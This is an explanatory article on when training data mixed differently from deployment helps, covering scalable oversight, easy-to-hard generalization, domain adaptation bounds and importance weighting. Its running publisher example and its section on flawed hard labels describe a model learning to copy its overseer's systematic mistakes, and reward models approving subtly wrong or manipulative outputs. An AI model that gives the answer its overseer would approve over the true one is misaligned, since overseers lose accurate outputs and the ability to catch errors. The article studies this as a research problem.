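# When training on a different distribution from deployment improves generalization of intended behaviour

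## What does it mean to train off the deployment distribution, and why would anyone do it?

A machine learning model is a program that learns a task from examples rather than following hand-written rules. The examples might be old hospital scans with doctors' diagnoses, or exam questions with their answers. A model's training distribution is the mix of cases, with labels or rewards, that people train it on. Its deployment distribution is the mix of cases it handles once it is in use, including hard ones.

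The usual advice is to train on data that resembles the data the system will see in deployment. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a system that learns to classify patients as healthy or ill from measurements such as blood pressure. If the patients in the training data reflect the population the system will serve, its diagnoses of new patients will be accurate. If most of them are old, the system may treat a younger patient's blood pressure as normal when it is a warning sign at that age.

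The mix of a training set is how many cases of each kind it contains. Matched training uses the deployment mix, while mismatched training deliberately uses a different one. In *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, González and Abu-Mostafa (2015) showed that a mismatched training set can beat a matched one on new cases, and that this does not depend on which function the model has to learn. Mismatched training differs from curriculum learning, which presents data from easy to hard and can leave the mix unchanged.

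When the mix of inputs changes, the correct answer to each input should stay the same. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. Kouw and Loog illustrate it with a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. Someone who asks passers-by on the main square will mostly meet people who live in the centre, and will hear "yes" more often than someone who goes door to door, even though each resident's opinion is the same either way. They contrast this with concept shift, using a medical example in which the definition of a "complication" widens between training and use, so that the same patient would now get a different label.

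### Where labels and rewards come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Post-training then shapes it for use. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the rest. In mathematics and programming, the reward can often be based on a computer's check of the answer, but for a medical explanation or a research plan it usually has to come from a person's judgement.

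Nobody can read and grade every output that reinforcement learning produces, so developers train a reward model to score them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers train a language model to answer users' questions, collect people's preferences between answers, and fit the reward model to those preferences. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score highly. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what people want. Developers therefore choose a training mix twice, first for the cases people judge and then for the cases on which the language model trains against the reward model.

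The overseer is whoever supplies the labels or rewards, which may be one person, a team, or people working with an AI assistant. All overseers make mistakes, and these can be random or systematic. An overseer who marks yes-or-no questions and slips at random one time in ten produces random label error. Nine in ten labels on any type of question are still correct, so a model with enough data can average out the mistakes. An overseer who always says yes to one recognizable type of question where the true answer is no produces systematic label error. Averaging can't remove this error, and more data only makes the wrong rule easier to learn.

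### Work that the overseer cannot reliably judge

Systematic errors are most likely where the work is too hard for the overseer to judge. AI researchers study this problem as scalable oversight, which goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an office-cleaning robot whose designers want, roughly, that a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result would be happy with it. Spending hours on every training example is impractical, so training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible. These signals don't perfectly track the real aim. For example, the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and a user who glances at the tidy floor can't tell whether it threw away the phone too.

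In that version of the problem, the overseer could judge the work properly, given time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) moved the emphasis to ability, because the systems to be supervised may outperform people on most of the skills the task requires. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers both versions, since it discusses rewarding the right behaviour even where people cannot efficiently judge it. Scalable oversight, then, is the problem of supervising work that people cannot reliably judge, whether they lack the time or the skill. The distinction matters in practice because a bigger budget can pay for more hours of checking, but that doesn't help if no available expert can produce a correct label.

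Researchers also use the phrase for the methods meant to solve the problem, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such methods in production. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to these methods, which is to train on something easier to supervise and rely on the model to generalize. In its example, a model is trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then relied on to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The simplest form of this alternative is to train deliberately on easy cases.

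Here, a case is easy if the overseer labels it reliably and hard if the overseer does not. A problem can therefore be very difficult to solve and still count as easy. For example, a computer may be unable to find the prime factors of a large number, but it can check proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them. A case is legible if the overseer can follow and check its answer.

Experiments on the subject need test questions with known answers, so experimenters use proxies for hardness. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used seven in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps in a solution. They use the term "easy-to-hard generalization" for performance on hard cases after training only on easy ones.

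### Four reasons for a deliberate mismatch

Some cases carry more information per label than others. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) gives the example of an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history, with both topics equally familiar and equally difficult. Suppose the error on each topic is one divided by the hours spent on it, and the student has 100 hours. Splitting them 90 to 10, as the exam does, gives an expected error of 0.9/90 + 0.1/10, or 2%. Splitting them 75 to 25 gives 0.9/75 + 0.1/25, or 1.6%, which is a fifth lower. By the eightieth hour of European history, another hour barely reduces the expected error, whereas the eleventh hour of Chinese history still reduces it much more. The whole gain comes from diminishing returns, because the study material is equally good throughout and neither topic helps with the other.

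Labels for hard questions also tend to cost more and contain more errors. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts answer 89.8% of questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, but at most 72% on GPQA, a test of difficult graduate-level science questions. On sufficiently specialized physics problems, people who hold or are studying for a doctorate can get as many as 40% wrong. There are also fewer hard questions available. The five MMLU subjects that Hase and colleagues used contain 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, which they take as a rough guide to the relative cost of collecting each kind. By that estimate, an overseer with a fixed budget can collect about twice as many easy labels as hard ones, with fewer errors among them.

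Another reason is that some cases are rare but important. Kouw and Loog point out that the vast majority of women who come forward for breast-cancer screening show no sign of the disease. A classifier that labels everyone "healthy" would have a low error rate on such data but miss every cancer. One remedy is to give the rare class more weight in training, which has much the same effect as adding copies of those cases. Unlike in the history exam, this may not reduce the average error, and may even raise it by causing false alarms. People accept that because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan.

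The last reason is that bad labels on hard cases can do harm. An overseer should normally accept free labels for hard cases if the only problems with such labels are expense and random noise, but systematic errors can make even free labels worth refusing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a model trained on systematically flawed judgements will make the kinds of errors that human reviewers tend to miss, because training has favoured whatever looks right to people. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* raises the same worry about reward models, which can come to approve outputs that are subtly incorrect, manipulative or harmful. This is serious because the person who checks the finished model often has the same blind spots as the person who labelled its training data. The amount of damage depends on how regular the overseer's errors are and how readily the model learns the pattern.

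### A running example

Suppose a publisher wants a model that reads an account of a study and assesses whether the headline claim follows from the data. Of every 1,000 cases the model will meet in deployment, 800 are easy, and the overseer, an editor with a general scientific education, labels them all correctly. The other 200 are hard because they depend on points of statistics. The editor labels 140 of these correctly and 60 wrongly. The 60 errors follow a pattern in which the study uses an impressive-looking method that cannot support the claim, and the editor marks the claim as sound. The editor may know which 200 cases are hard but cannot tell which 60 are mislabelled.

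Matched training uses all 1,000 cases in their natural proportions, so the inputs match deployment exactly, but 6% of the labels are wrong. Training on only the 800 easy cases makes every label correct but leaves out a fifth of the work the model will do in deployment. Oversampling the hard cases also creates a mismatch. If they made up half of the training set, the model would see far more of the statistics it needs, but the share of wrong labels would rise from 6% to 15%.

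The four reasons conflict. Diminishing returns favour giving hard cases more than their natural one-fifth share of the training data, if their labels are good and they are otherwise like the easy cases. The importance of rare cases also favours this if printing a false claim would seriously harm the publisher. Price and cleanliness favour the easy cases, and the pattern in the editor's errors is an argument for leaving the hard ones out altogether. Which reasons should take priority depends on how bad the hard labels are and how much of what a model learns from easy cases carries over to hard ones, both of which are empirical questions.

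Two different behaviours fit the editor's labels on the easy cases. The intended behaviour is to give the true answer on every case. The overseer-copying behaviour is to give the answer the editor would approve, even when the editor is wrong. The two behaviours give the same answers on all 800 easy cases and 140 of the hard ones, so they score differently on a training set only if it includes some of the remaining 60 hard cases.

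Accuracy, the share of right answers on a test, does not distinguish these behaviours well. A model that gives its best estimate of the truth, as the publisher intends, might still do badly on the hard cases because it knows too little statistics. A model that copies its overseer, the editor, might do rather well because the editor is usually right. If the editor also writes the test's answer key, copying gets full marks and the 60 errors count as right answers.

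Adding more easy labels does not remove the ambiguity. According to AISI, training data determine behaviour only on the inputs they contain. Infinitely many functions can match the data but differ on other inputs. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, which are its tendencies to learn some functions rather than others. These biases come from its architecture, training algorithm and other design choices. Even if all 800 easy labels in the training set are correct, the biases determine what the model does on the other 200 cases.

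## Can a mismatched training set beat a matched one when every label is equally good?

Suppose the publisher's editor could label hard cases as reliably as easy ones. A training set with a different mix of inputs from deployment can still do better than a matched one, either because some inputs are more informative about the underlying rule than others or because of diminishing returns like those in the history exam.

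### Fitting a line to noisy measurements

A straight-line fit shows the effect and can be checked by hand. Suppose an engineer wants to predict an instrument's reading y from a setting x between −1 and 1, and will use all settings in that range equally often. The true relation is a straight line, but each measured reading has random noise with variance s². The engineer takes n measurements and fits a line by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest total squared distance from the readings.

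If the training settings balance around zero, the variance of the prediction at setting x is (s²/n)(1 + x²/m), where m is the average of x² over the training settings. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the line's height, and x²/m from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more towards the edges. In use, x² averages 1/3. Under matched training, m is also about 1/3, so the average variance is about (s²/n)(1 + 1) = 2s²/n. If the engineer instead takes half the measurements at −1 and half at 1, m is 1 and the average variance is (s²/n)(1 + 1/3) = 4s²/(3n). This is a third lower with the same number of equally noisy labels, because widely separated points determine the slope more precisely.

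This works only if the true relationship is a line. Suppose it is the curve y = cx² instead. With plenty of matched data, the best line is flat at height c/3. Its squared bias, the average squared gap between the line and the curve, is c² times the average of (x² − 1/3)², or 4c²/45. The end-point design also produces a flat line, but at height c, the curve's height at both ends. Its squared bias is c² times the average of (x² − 1)², or 8c²/15, which is six times as large.

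Total error is variance plus squared bias. The end-point design reduces variance by 2s²/3n but adds 4c²/9 to squared bias, so the two designs have equal error at roughly n = 1.5s²/c². With s = 1 and c = 0.2, that is about 38 measurements. The end-point design has lower error at 20 measurements (0.088 against 0.104) and higher error at 100 (0.035 against 0.024). The crossover is approximate because the curve also makes the fitted line vary slightly from one random matched sample to the next, which these formulas leave out.

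The engineer also can't detect the curvature from the end-point data, because a line can pass exactly through the average reading at each of two settings, whatever the curve does in between. Any guarantee about the middle of the range requires an assumption about the shape of the relation. Similarly, when a training set leaves out part of the deployment distribution, any guarantee about that part requires an assumption of this kind.

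### The dual distribution

González and Abu-Mostafa define the dual distribution of a test distribution as the training distribution that gives the lowest expected test error. Because the expectation averages over training sets, noise and possible target functions (the rules the model might have to learn), a dual distribution can be chosen before anyone has seen a label. Active learning, by contrast, usually uses the labels collected so far to choose new training points.

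Most mismatches between training and test distributions don't help. In *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, González (2015) compared pairs of training and test distributions drawn from a set of 31, using 1,000 random classification tasks for each pair. Training on the mismatched distribution beat training on the test distribution in most runs for only 14% of the pairs. In a similar simulation where the model had to predict a number, the figure was 30% with 100 training points, 21% with 500 and 20% with 3,000. Some mismatches therefore still helped with larger samples.

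A chapter of the same thesis, *The dual distribution*, works through a small example. There are five possible inputs, −3/4, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 3/4, and the test uses only −3/4, 0 and 1/4, each a third of the time. The model is a sum of one cosine wave and one sine wave, and it gets three training examples. The best training distribution puts 42% of its weight on the two inputs that never appear in the test and none on 1/4. It can leave out 1/4 because every curve this model can represent has opposite values at 1/4 and −3/4, so a measurement at −3/4 also gives information about the value at 1/4. Compared with matched training, this distribution reduces the expected error caused by noise from 1.58 to 1.14 times the noise variance, or by 28%.

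The gain depends heavily on the test distribution and the model. In simulations with 100 training points, González found that the dual distribution cut error by 46% when the test inputs followed an exponential distribution and by 21% when they followed a narrow bell curve, but by only 0.5% when they were spread evenly over the range. The straight line gained a third from an even spread because its ends were especially informative, but the simulations used waves, which have no such ends. When González reduced the noise far enough in one example, the dual distribution became the test distribution, much as matched training is better for the curve cx² once bias outweighs noise.

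Often the training set already exists and nobody can sample it differently. González therefore weighted the existing examples in 17 benchmark datasets to mimic samples from an estimated dual distribution. Error fell on all six classification datasets, for instance from 27.5% to 25.7% on one about breast cancer. On the eleven datasets with numerical targets, results improved slightly for eight and did not change for three. Gains this small are unsurprising, since putting heavy weights on a few examples reduces the effective number of examples.

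### Typical examples for small budgets

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derived a formula for kernel regression, a much broader family of models. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from the labels of training inputs, using a measure of similarity called a kernel. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under some conditions, so the formula also applies to some networks.

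The kernel breaks any target function into a set of patterns, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Over the training distribution, these patterns all have the same average size and do not vary together. From a limited number of examples, the model learns some of them almost completely and others hardly at all. The overlap matrix's entry for patterns i and j is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over test inputs. Its diagonal entries give each pattern's size on the test distribution, and the others show which patterns vary together there. When the two distributions match, the overlap matrix is the identity matrix.

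Subtracting a suitable multiple of the identity matrix from the overlap matrix gives the shifted overlap matrix O′, which is zero when the training and test distributions match. Without label noise, the model's test error equals the error it would have if tested on its training distribution plus vᵀO′v, where v lists how much of each pattern remains unlearned. This extra term is negative when the patterns the model has failed to learn are weaker in the test inputs than in the training inputs, because missing them then causes less error.

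That explains why a model can do better on a shifted test than on inputs like its training data. An overseer has the opposite problem, because the test is fixed and the overseer chooses the training mix. Changing the mix changes both parts of the formula, so Canatar and colleagues had a computer search for the training probabilities that minimized the whole formula.

They tried this on images of handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, with a test that weighted all the images equally. With 30 training examples, the best training distribution favoured typical digits, those near the centre of their class by the kernel's measure of similarity. With more examples, the best distribution was flatter, and one tuned for a small training set could do worse than the alternatives on a larger one. Experiments with kernel regression and with networks 2,000 units wide agreed with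 these predictions. A plausible reason is that an odd-looking 8 is misleading when it is one of only a few examples, but once the training set has many ordinary 8s, another one adds almost nothing.

A second example from the same work resembles the end-point design. The target depends on 60 input directions, but 40 of them carry nearly all of the signal. With fewer than 60 training examples, varying the training inputs only along those 40 can be better. With more examples it is worse, because the model cannot learn about the other 20 from such inputs, however many there are.

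The digit experiment is evidence that a good mismatch exists, but it is of limited use for finding one in practice. Canatar and colleagues point out that their method needs the exact test distribution, relies on a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and covers neural networks only when they behave like kernels. The search also used the correct labels of all the images in the pool, and someone who had those labels would have little reason to train on only 30 images.

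Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues found a similar dependence on budget when they studied how to prune image datasets in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). They concluded that pruning should keep the easy examples when data are scarce and the hard ones when data are plentiful. In their theory, an example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between two classes. Such an example may still have a reliable label, so the finding is about which examples are informative, not which ones an overseer can judge.

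### Dividing a budget between unrelated kinds of case

A mismatch can help even if no single input is more informative than another. The clearest example is the history exam of Medvedev and colleagues, where the 75 to 25 split of study hours follows from a little algebra. If q is the share of hours spent on European history, the expected error is proportional to 0.9/q + 0.1/(1−q). At the best split, shifting a little time from one topic to the other doesn't reduce the error, so 0.9/q² = 0.1/(1−q)². Taking square roots gives q/(1−q) = 3, so q = 0.75.

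Medvedev and colleagues generalize this to any number of kinds of case, provided that examples of one kind neither help nor hurt performance on the others. Suppose the error on kind k is about Aₖ/nₖ^α, where nₖ is the number of training examples of that kind, Aₖ measures how much data the kind takes to learn, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the error falls. In large samples, the best share of training for kind k is proportional to (pₖAₖ)^(1/(1+α)), where pₖ is its share of the test. When α is 1, this is a square root, which pulls unequal shares closer together. When α is smaller, there is less to gain. If α is 1/2, the best split for the exam is about 81 to 19, and it reduces error by less than 3%.

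The publisher's deployment contains four easy cases for every hard one. If both kinds took equally long to learn and had equally good labels, the best training set under the rule would have two easy cases for every hard one, so a third of it would be hard. If the error on hard cases were four times as high at the same sample size, half of the training set should be hard. The calculation assumes that nothing the model learns from easy cases helps it with hard ones, whereas training only on easy cases depends on that help.

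Some forms of transfer would not change the best mix of training examples. Medvedev and colleagues consider a model in which all kinds of case share some structure, which every example helps to learn equally, and each kind also has structure that can be learned only from its own examples. The benefit of transfer then depends only on the total number of examples, not on the mix. Training only on easy examples needs stronger transfer than this, because the easy examples have to replace the hard ones entirely.

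The gains can be much larger when there are many rare cases. Suppose a model gets a fact right if it has seen it in training and wrong otherwise, and the k-th most common fact appears in the test with frequency proportional to k^(−1.5). With N training examples, the error under matched training is proportional to N^(−1/3), because many examples repeat common facts. Under the best mix, it is proportional to N^(−1/2). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about a thousand times as much data under matched training, but only a hundred times as much under the best mix. In the exam, by contrast, the mismatch reduced the error by a fixed fraction but did not change how quickly it fell with more data.

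Medvedev and colleagues also studied problems that combine several skills. If a model performs each step correctly with probability r, independently of the other steps, it solves a k-step problem with probability r^k. At 99% per step, it solves about 90% of ten-step problems but 61% of fifty-step ones, so errors on rare skills do more harm in long problems. To test this, they invented skills that each turn one digit into another according to a random table. They then had a small language model, with about 50 million parameters, apply a chain of 10 to 50 skills to a starting digit, with some skills appearing far more often than others.

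One model was trained on problems just like the test, and another on a mix in which 30% of the data was single-skill exercises that covered all the skills equally often. On problems that chained ten skills, the mixed training reached an error of 6.5% after 1.7 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes), while matched training needed 4.1 billion. The speed-up was 2.6 times for chains of 30 skills and 2.2 times for chains of 50. However, the exercises were shorter than the test problems as well as more evenly spread over the skills, so part of the speed-up may have come from practising one step at a time.

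Medvedev and colleagues prove that with three or more unrelated kinds of case, some mismatched training mix beats the matched one for almost every possible test mix, provided that more data changes the error on at least one kind. "Almost every" means that a test mix picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. A test in which every kind is equally common and equally quick to learn can be an exception. The theorem gives no minimum size for the gain, so it could be too small to justify searching for the right mix.

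### Would a better learner remove the advantage?

In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) objects that earlier results of this kind held the learning method fixed. The mismatch might only be compensating for a poor learning method, in which case the remedy would be a better method rather than a different training set.

A mismatched training set sometimes beats a matched one, as parity functions show. A parity function takes a string of zeros and ones, looks at a hidden subset of the positions, and returns whether the number of ones there is odd. If every bit is a fair coin flip, no single bit helps predict the answer, so a neural network that learns by small adjustments gets almost no signal about which positions matter. Sparse inputs, which are mostly zeros, do provide that signal. Suppose there are five hidden positions and each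 holds a one with probability 0.1. The answer is "odd" about 70% of the time when a given hidden position holds a one, and about 30% of the time when it holds a zero. Positions outside the hidden set show no such difference.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi proved this in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023). Their data mixed sparse inputs with dense inputs, which have about as many ones as zeros. Under certain conditions, a two-layer network trained on the sparse inputs first could learn large parities in fewer steps than any fully connected network trained on the same data in random order. This is strictly a result about curriculum learning, since the full dataset was the same in both cases, but the first phase of training used a deliberately unrepresentative part of it. Medvedev and colleagues cite the work as a hint that changing the distribution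 can bring even larger computational benefits than rebalancing a mix.

A better learner removes this advantage, because the difficulty came from the way the network learns. If the labels contain no noise, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, and school algebra recovers the hidden positions from slightly more random examples than there are bits.

The objection fails in other cases. No algorithm can recall an arbitrary fact that never appeared in its training data. In the straight-line example, least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased method that combines the readings linearly, so no other method of that type could close the gap between the matched and end-point designs. These examples concern how much data a learner needs, whereas Pérez-Guijarro asks whether a mismatch can determine if a task is learnable at all.

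Pérez-Guijarro pairs each training distribution with the best efficient learning algorithm for it. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time and the number of examples it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length and the required precision. Each task is a function that maps a string of n bits to 0 or 1. If one-way functions exist, some tasks can be learned efficiently from a mismatched training distribution but not by any efficient algorithm from the matched one.

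A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, given how hard it is to factor the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography would be insecure if they did not.

The proof uses one-way functions to build a family of functions, each with its own secret key of n bits. Anyone who has the key can compute every output quickly, but without it the outputs look random. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function on n of its 2^n possible inputs, so that each of those outputs gives one bit of the key. The test draws all inputs with equal probability. For n = 100, the chance that a random input is one of the special ones is less than one in 10^28, so a matched training set will practically never contain any. Even the best efficient learner trained on such a set gets no more than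 about three-quarters of the answers right on average. A training set drawn only from the 100 special inputs will contain all of them after about 500 draws, and the learner can then read off the key and compute everything else.

Unlimited computing power would remove the advantage here too, because a learner could try all 2^100 keys on the matched examples until one fit. The theorem is therefore about learners with realistic limits on computation, which includes every learner anyone can build.

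The construction is artificial. An earlier one in the same paper is even more so, because it hides the useful information in how often each input occurs in the training data. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that this may look contrived, since there may be no efficient way to sample from such a distribution. The version with the key avoids that problem, but it still requires that a few examples be far more informative than the rest and that the training set's designer know which ones they are. An overseer choosing easy cases has no comparable assurance that those cases contain the information needed to solve the hard ones.

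One version of the paper also gives a condition under which matched training is enough. It calls a family of functions regular if the number of distinct inputs in a training set reliably measures how much the set reveals, which means roughly that all examples are equally informative. If the test draws every input with equal probability and a regular family is efficiently learnable from some training distribution, it is also efficiently learnable from the matched one. The result does not extend to other test distributions. It also does not capture differences in efficiency as small as the fifth that the history student saves, so a family can meet the condition and still be learned more efficiently from a mismatched training set.

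## What do domain adaptation bounds promise about hard cases nobody has labelled?

An overseer who trains a model only on easy cases relies on it to apply what it learned to the hard ones. Researchers study this kind of transfer as domain adaptation. The learner has labelled examples from a source domain but few or none from the target domain, where people will use the model. A common example is a spam filter trained on many users' email and then given to a new user. For the publisher's model, the source domain is the easy cases and the target domain is the hard ones.

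### A ceiling on the error

The best-known result in the field comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as "sound" and "unsound". Let H be the set of all rules that the model could learn. For every rule in H,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is how often the rule is wrong on easy cases. The term ½d, where d is the HΔH-divergence, measures how much the two domains differ, using pairs of rules in H. Any two rules disagree at some rate on easy cases and at some rate on hard ones, and ½d is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs. The term λ is the smallest sum of easy-case error and hard-case error that any single rule in H achieves, so a large λ means that no rule in H has low error on both.

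To prove the bound, let h be the trained model's rule and h* the best joint rule. Whenever h is wrong on a hard case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So h's error on hard cases is at most h*'s error there plus the rate at which they disagree there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree on easy cases. If they disagree on an easy case, one of them must be wrong, so the rate at which they disagree there is at most the sum of their error rates on easy cases. Therefore h's error on hard cases is at most its error on easy cases plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the two domains.

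Suppose the source error is 0.02, ½d is 0.15 and λ is 0.05. The error on the hard cases is then at most 0.22, so the model gets at least 78% of them right and may do much better.

A small λ guarantees that a good rule exists, but training may still find a bad one. Suppose H contains both the intended behaviour and the behaviour of copying the editor from the publisher's example. Then λ is zero, because the intended behaviour makes no errors. A model that copies the editor also has zero source error, but it is wrong on 60 of the 200 hard cases, or 30%. The bound still holds, because the two behaviours never disagree on easy cases and disagree on 30% of hard ones, which makes ½d at least 0.3.

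### Which terms can an overseer measure?

Labels on easy cases are enough to estimate the source error, and estimating the divergence takes only unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier can only guess, it has found no difference between the domains. If it misidentifies 10% of each, the estimate of ½d is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. A guarantee needs a figure at least as large as the true divergence, but this estimate can be too low, because it considers single rules rather than pairs of rules, and because finding the best rule is computationally intractable for most classes of rules.

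Nobody can measure λ without labels for hard cases, since it includes h*'s error on them. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Their experiments classified Amazon reviews of different types of product as positive or negative. They treated λ as negligible because one good rule probably exists for all products, which is to count positive words in favour and negative words against. It is much less obvious that one learnable rule would work for both the publisher's easy claims and its hard ones.

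Most other bounds have the same gap. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) compares about two dozen groups of results and marks most of them as containing a term that learners cannot estimate.

### Why the ceiling is often too high to be useful

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a ceiling above 1 rules nothing out. A large divergence can push the ceiling that high. Suppose 95% of the hard cases mention an advanced statistical method and none of the easy ones do. If H is rich enough, it contains two rules that differ on exactly the texts that mention one. These rules disagree on 95% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, so ½d is at least 0.95. With a source error of 0.02 and a λ of 0.05, the ceiling is at least 1.02, even if the model's true error on hard cases is 0.03.

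A simpler H lowers the divergence but tends to raise λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) mentions the extreme case, in which H contains only "always yes" and "always no". The divergence is then zero for any two domains, but neither rule is likely to be accurate. A rich class, such as the class of large neural networks, has the opposite problem. It probably contains a rule that works well in both domains, but it also contains many pairs of rules that disagree only on hard cases.

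Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds a further correction to the bound. Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers with 1,600 word features and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews of each type, the correction alone is nearly 10 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews of each. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, so they tested the theory's qualitative predictions instead. These held up. For example, classifiers trained on product types more distant from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews.

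A high bound is not evidence that a mismatch does harm. If leaving out the hard cases raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.6, the true error may have risen, stayed the same or fallen. The bound also can't explain why a mismatch helps, because d and λ can only add to it. The engineer who took measurements only at the two ends of the range reduced the variance by a third, but the distance between training and test settings could only raise a bound of this form.

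### Adding a few labels for hard cases

Now suppose the overseer has m labels, of which a share β are for hard cases. Training minimizes α times the error on the hard examples plus 1 − α times the error on the easy ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting model's error on hard cases is at most

E* + 4C√(α²/β + (1−α)²/(1−β)) + 2(1−α)(½d + λ),

leaving out the sampling correction for d. E* is the lowest error on hard cases that any rule in H achieves. C is larger for richer classes and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

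The square root is smallest when α equals β, which weights every example equally. The last term falls as α rises, so the best α is never below β. Under this bound, each hard label should therefore get at least as much weight as each easy one, even when hard labels are very scarce.

With 5,000 source labels, 500 target labels, and values of d and λ close to those in the review experiments, the best α is about 0.21, so each target label counts about 2.6 times as much as a source label. Once there are about 3,130 target labels, the best α is 1, and even an unlimited supply of source labels is not worth using. By then, the error that the distance between the domains might add outweighs any error that more source data could remove. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which borrows the theorem as an analogy for adapting robot-control models, notes that adding target labels shrinks the divergence's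 weight in the bound but leaves the divergence itself unchanged.

All of this assumes that the target labels are correct, which many of the editor's labels for hard cases are not.

### Importance weighting

A learner can also correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by its density ratio, which is how common the input is in deployment divided by how common it is in training. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this method in 2000. With these weights, the average weighted error on the training distribution equals the average error in deployment. If hard cases make up 20% of deployment but 50% of training, each hard example gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each easy one gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

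The weights become extreme when hard cases are very rare in training. If one of 1,000 training examples is hard, its weight is 0.2/0.001 = 200, a fifth of the total weight. By the usual measure of effective sample size, the weighted set is equivalent to about 25 equally weighted examples. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) gives simple cases where the method fails, and proves guarantees that depend on the average squared weight being bounded. In this example, that average is about 41.

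If the training set contains no hard cases, the ratio is 0.2/0, which is undefined. Reweighting the easy examples can't make up for this, because none of them shows what happens on a hard case. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. The HΔH-divergence is still defined when the two domains don't overlap, and it can be small if the rules in H rarely disagree where the domains differ.

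### Making easy and hard cases look alike

Since the ceiling rises with d, some methods try to reduce d. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called an internal representation. These methods train the network to make the representations of source and target inputs indistinguishable while keeping the source error low.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which this makes the target error worse. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both, so λ is zero. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and the divergence is zero. But the correct answer at 0.8 is now "yes" for a source input and "no"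 for a target input. Any answer at a given point is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so a rule's two error rates add up to 1. Training that removes all source error therefore produces a target error of 100%. The bound still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but a learner cannot detect that rise without target labels.

Alignment also causes errors when the domains have different proportions of each answer. Suppose 80% of claims in easy cases are sound, but only 30% in hard cases. If the representations match exactly, the model will answer "sound" equally often in both domains, so its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 50%. Zhao and colleagues prove a numerically weaker lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment.

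They then applied one of these methods to recognizing digits, using three image collections with different digit frequencies. In four transfer tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, although other effects of long training could contribute to the decline.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs cannot, in general, do without either a small divergence or a small λ. The two together are enough for it to succeed. If either is missing, then even under covariate shift, for any algorithm and any amount of data there is a task on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the target cases wrong.

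One of their constructions uses numbered points, closely spaced along a line. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled "no", and the target consists of the even-numbered points. Simple rules can barely separate the two interleaved sets, so the divergence is tiny. The even-numbered points might all be "yes" or all be "no". Both possibilities satisfy covariate shift, because no point belongs to both domains, and the learner gets the same data either way. Covariate shift is an equally weak assumption when an overseer leaves out all the hard cases. It may well hold, but that doesn't help a model trained without any of the answers to those cases.

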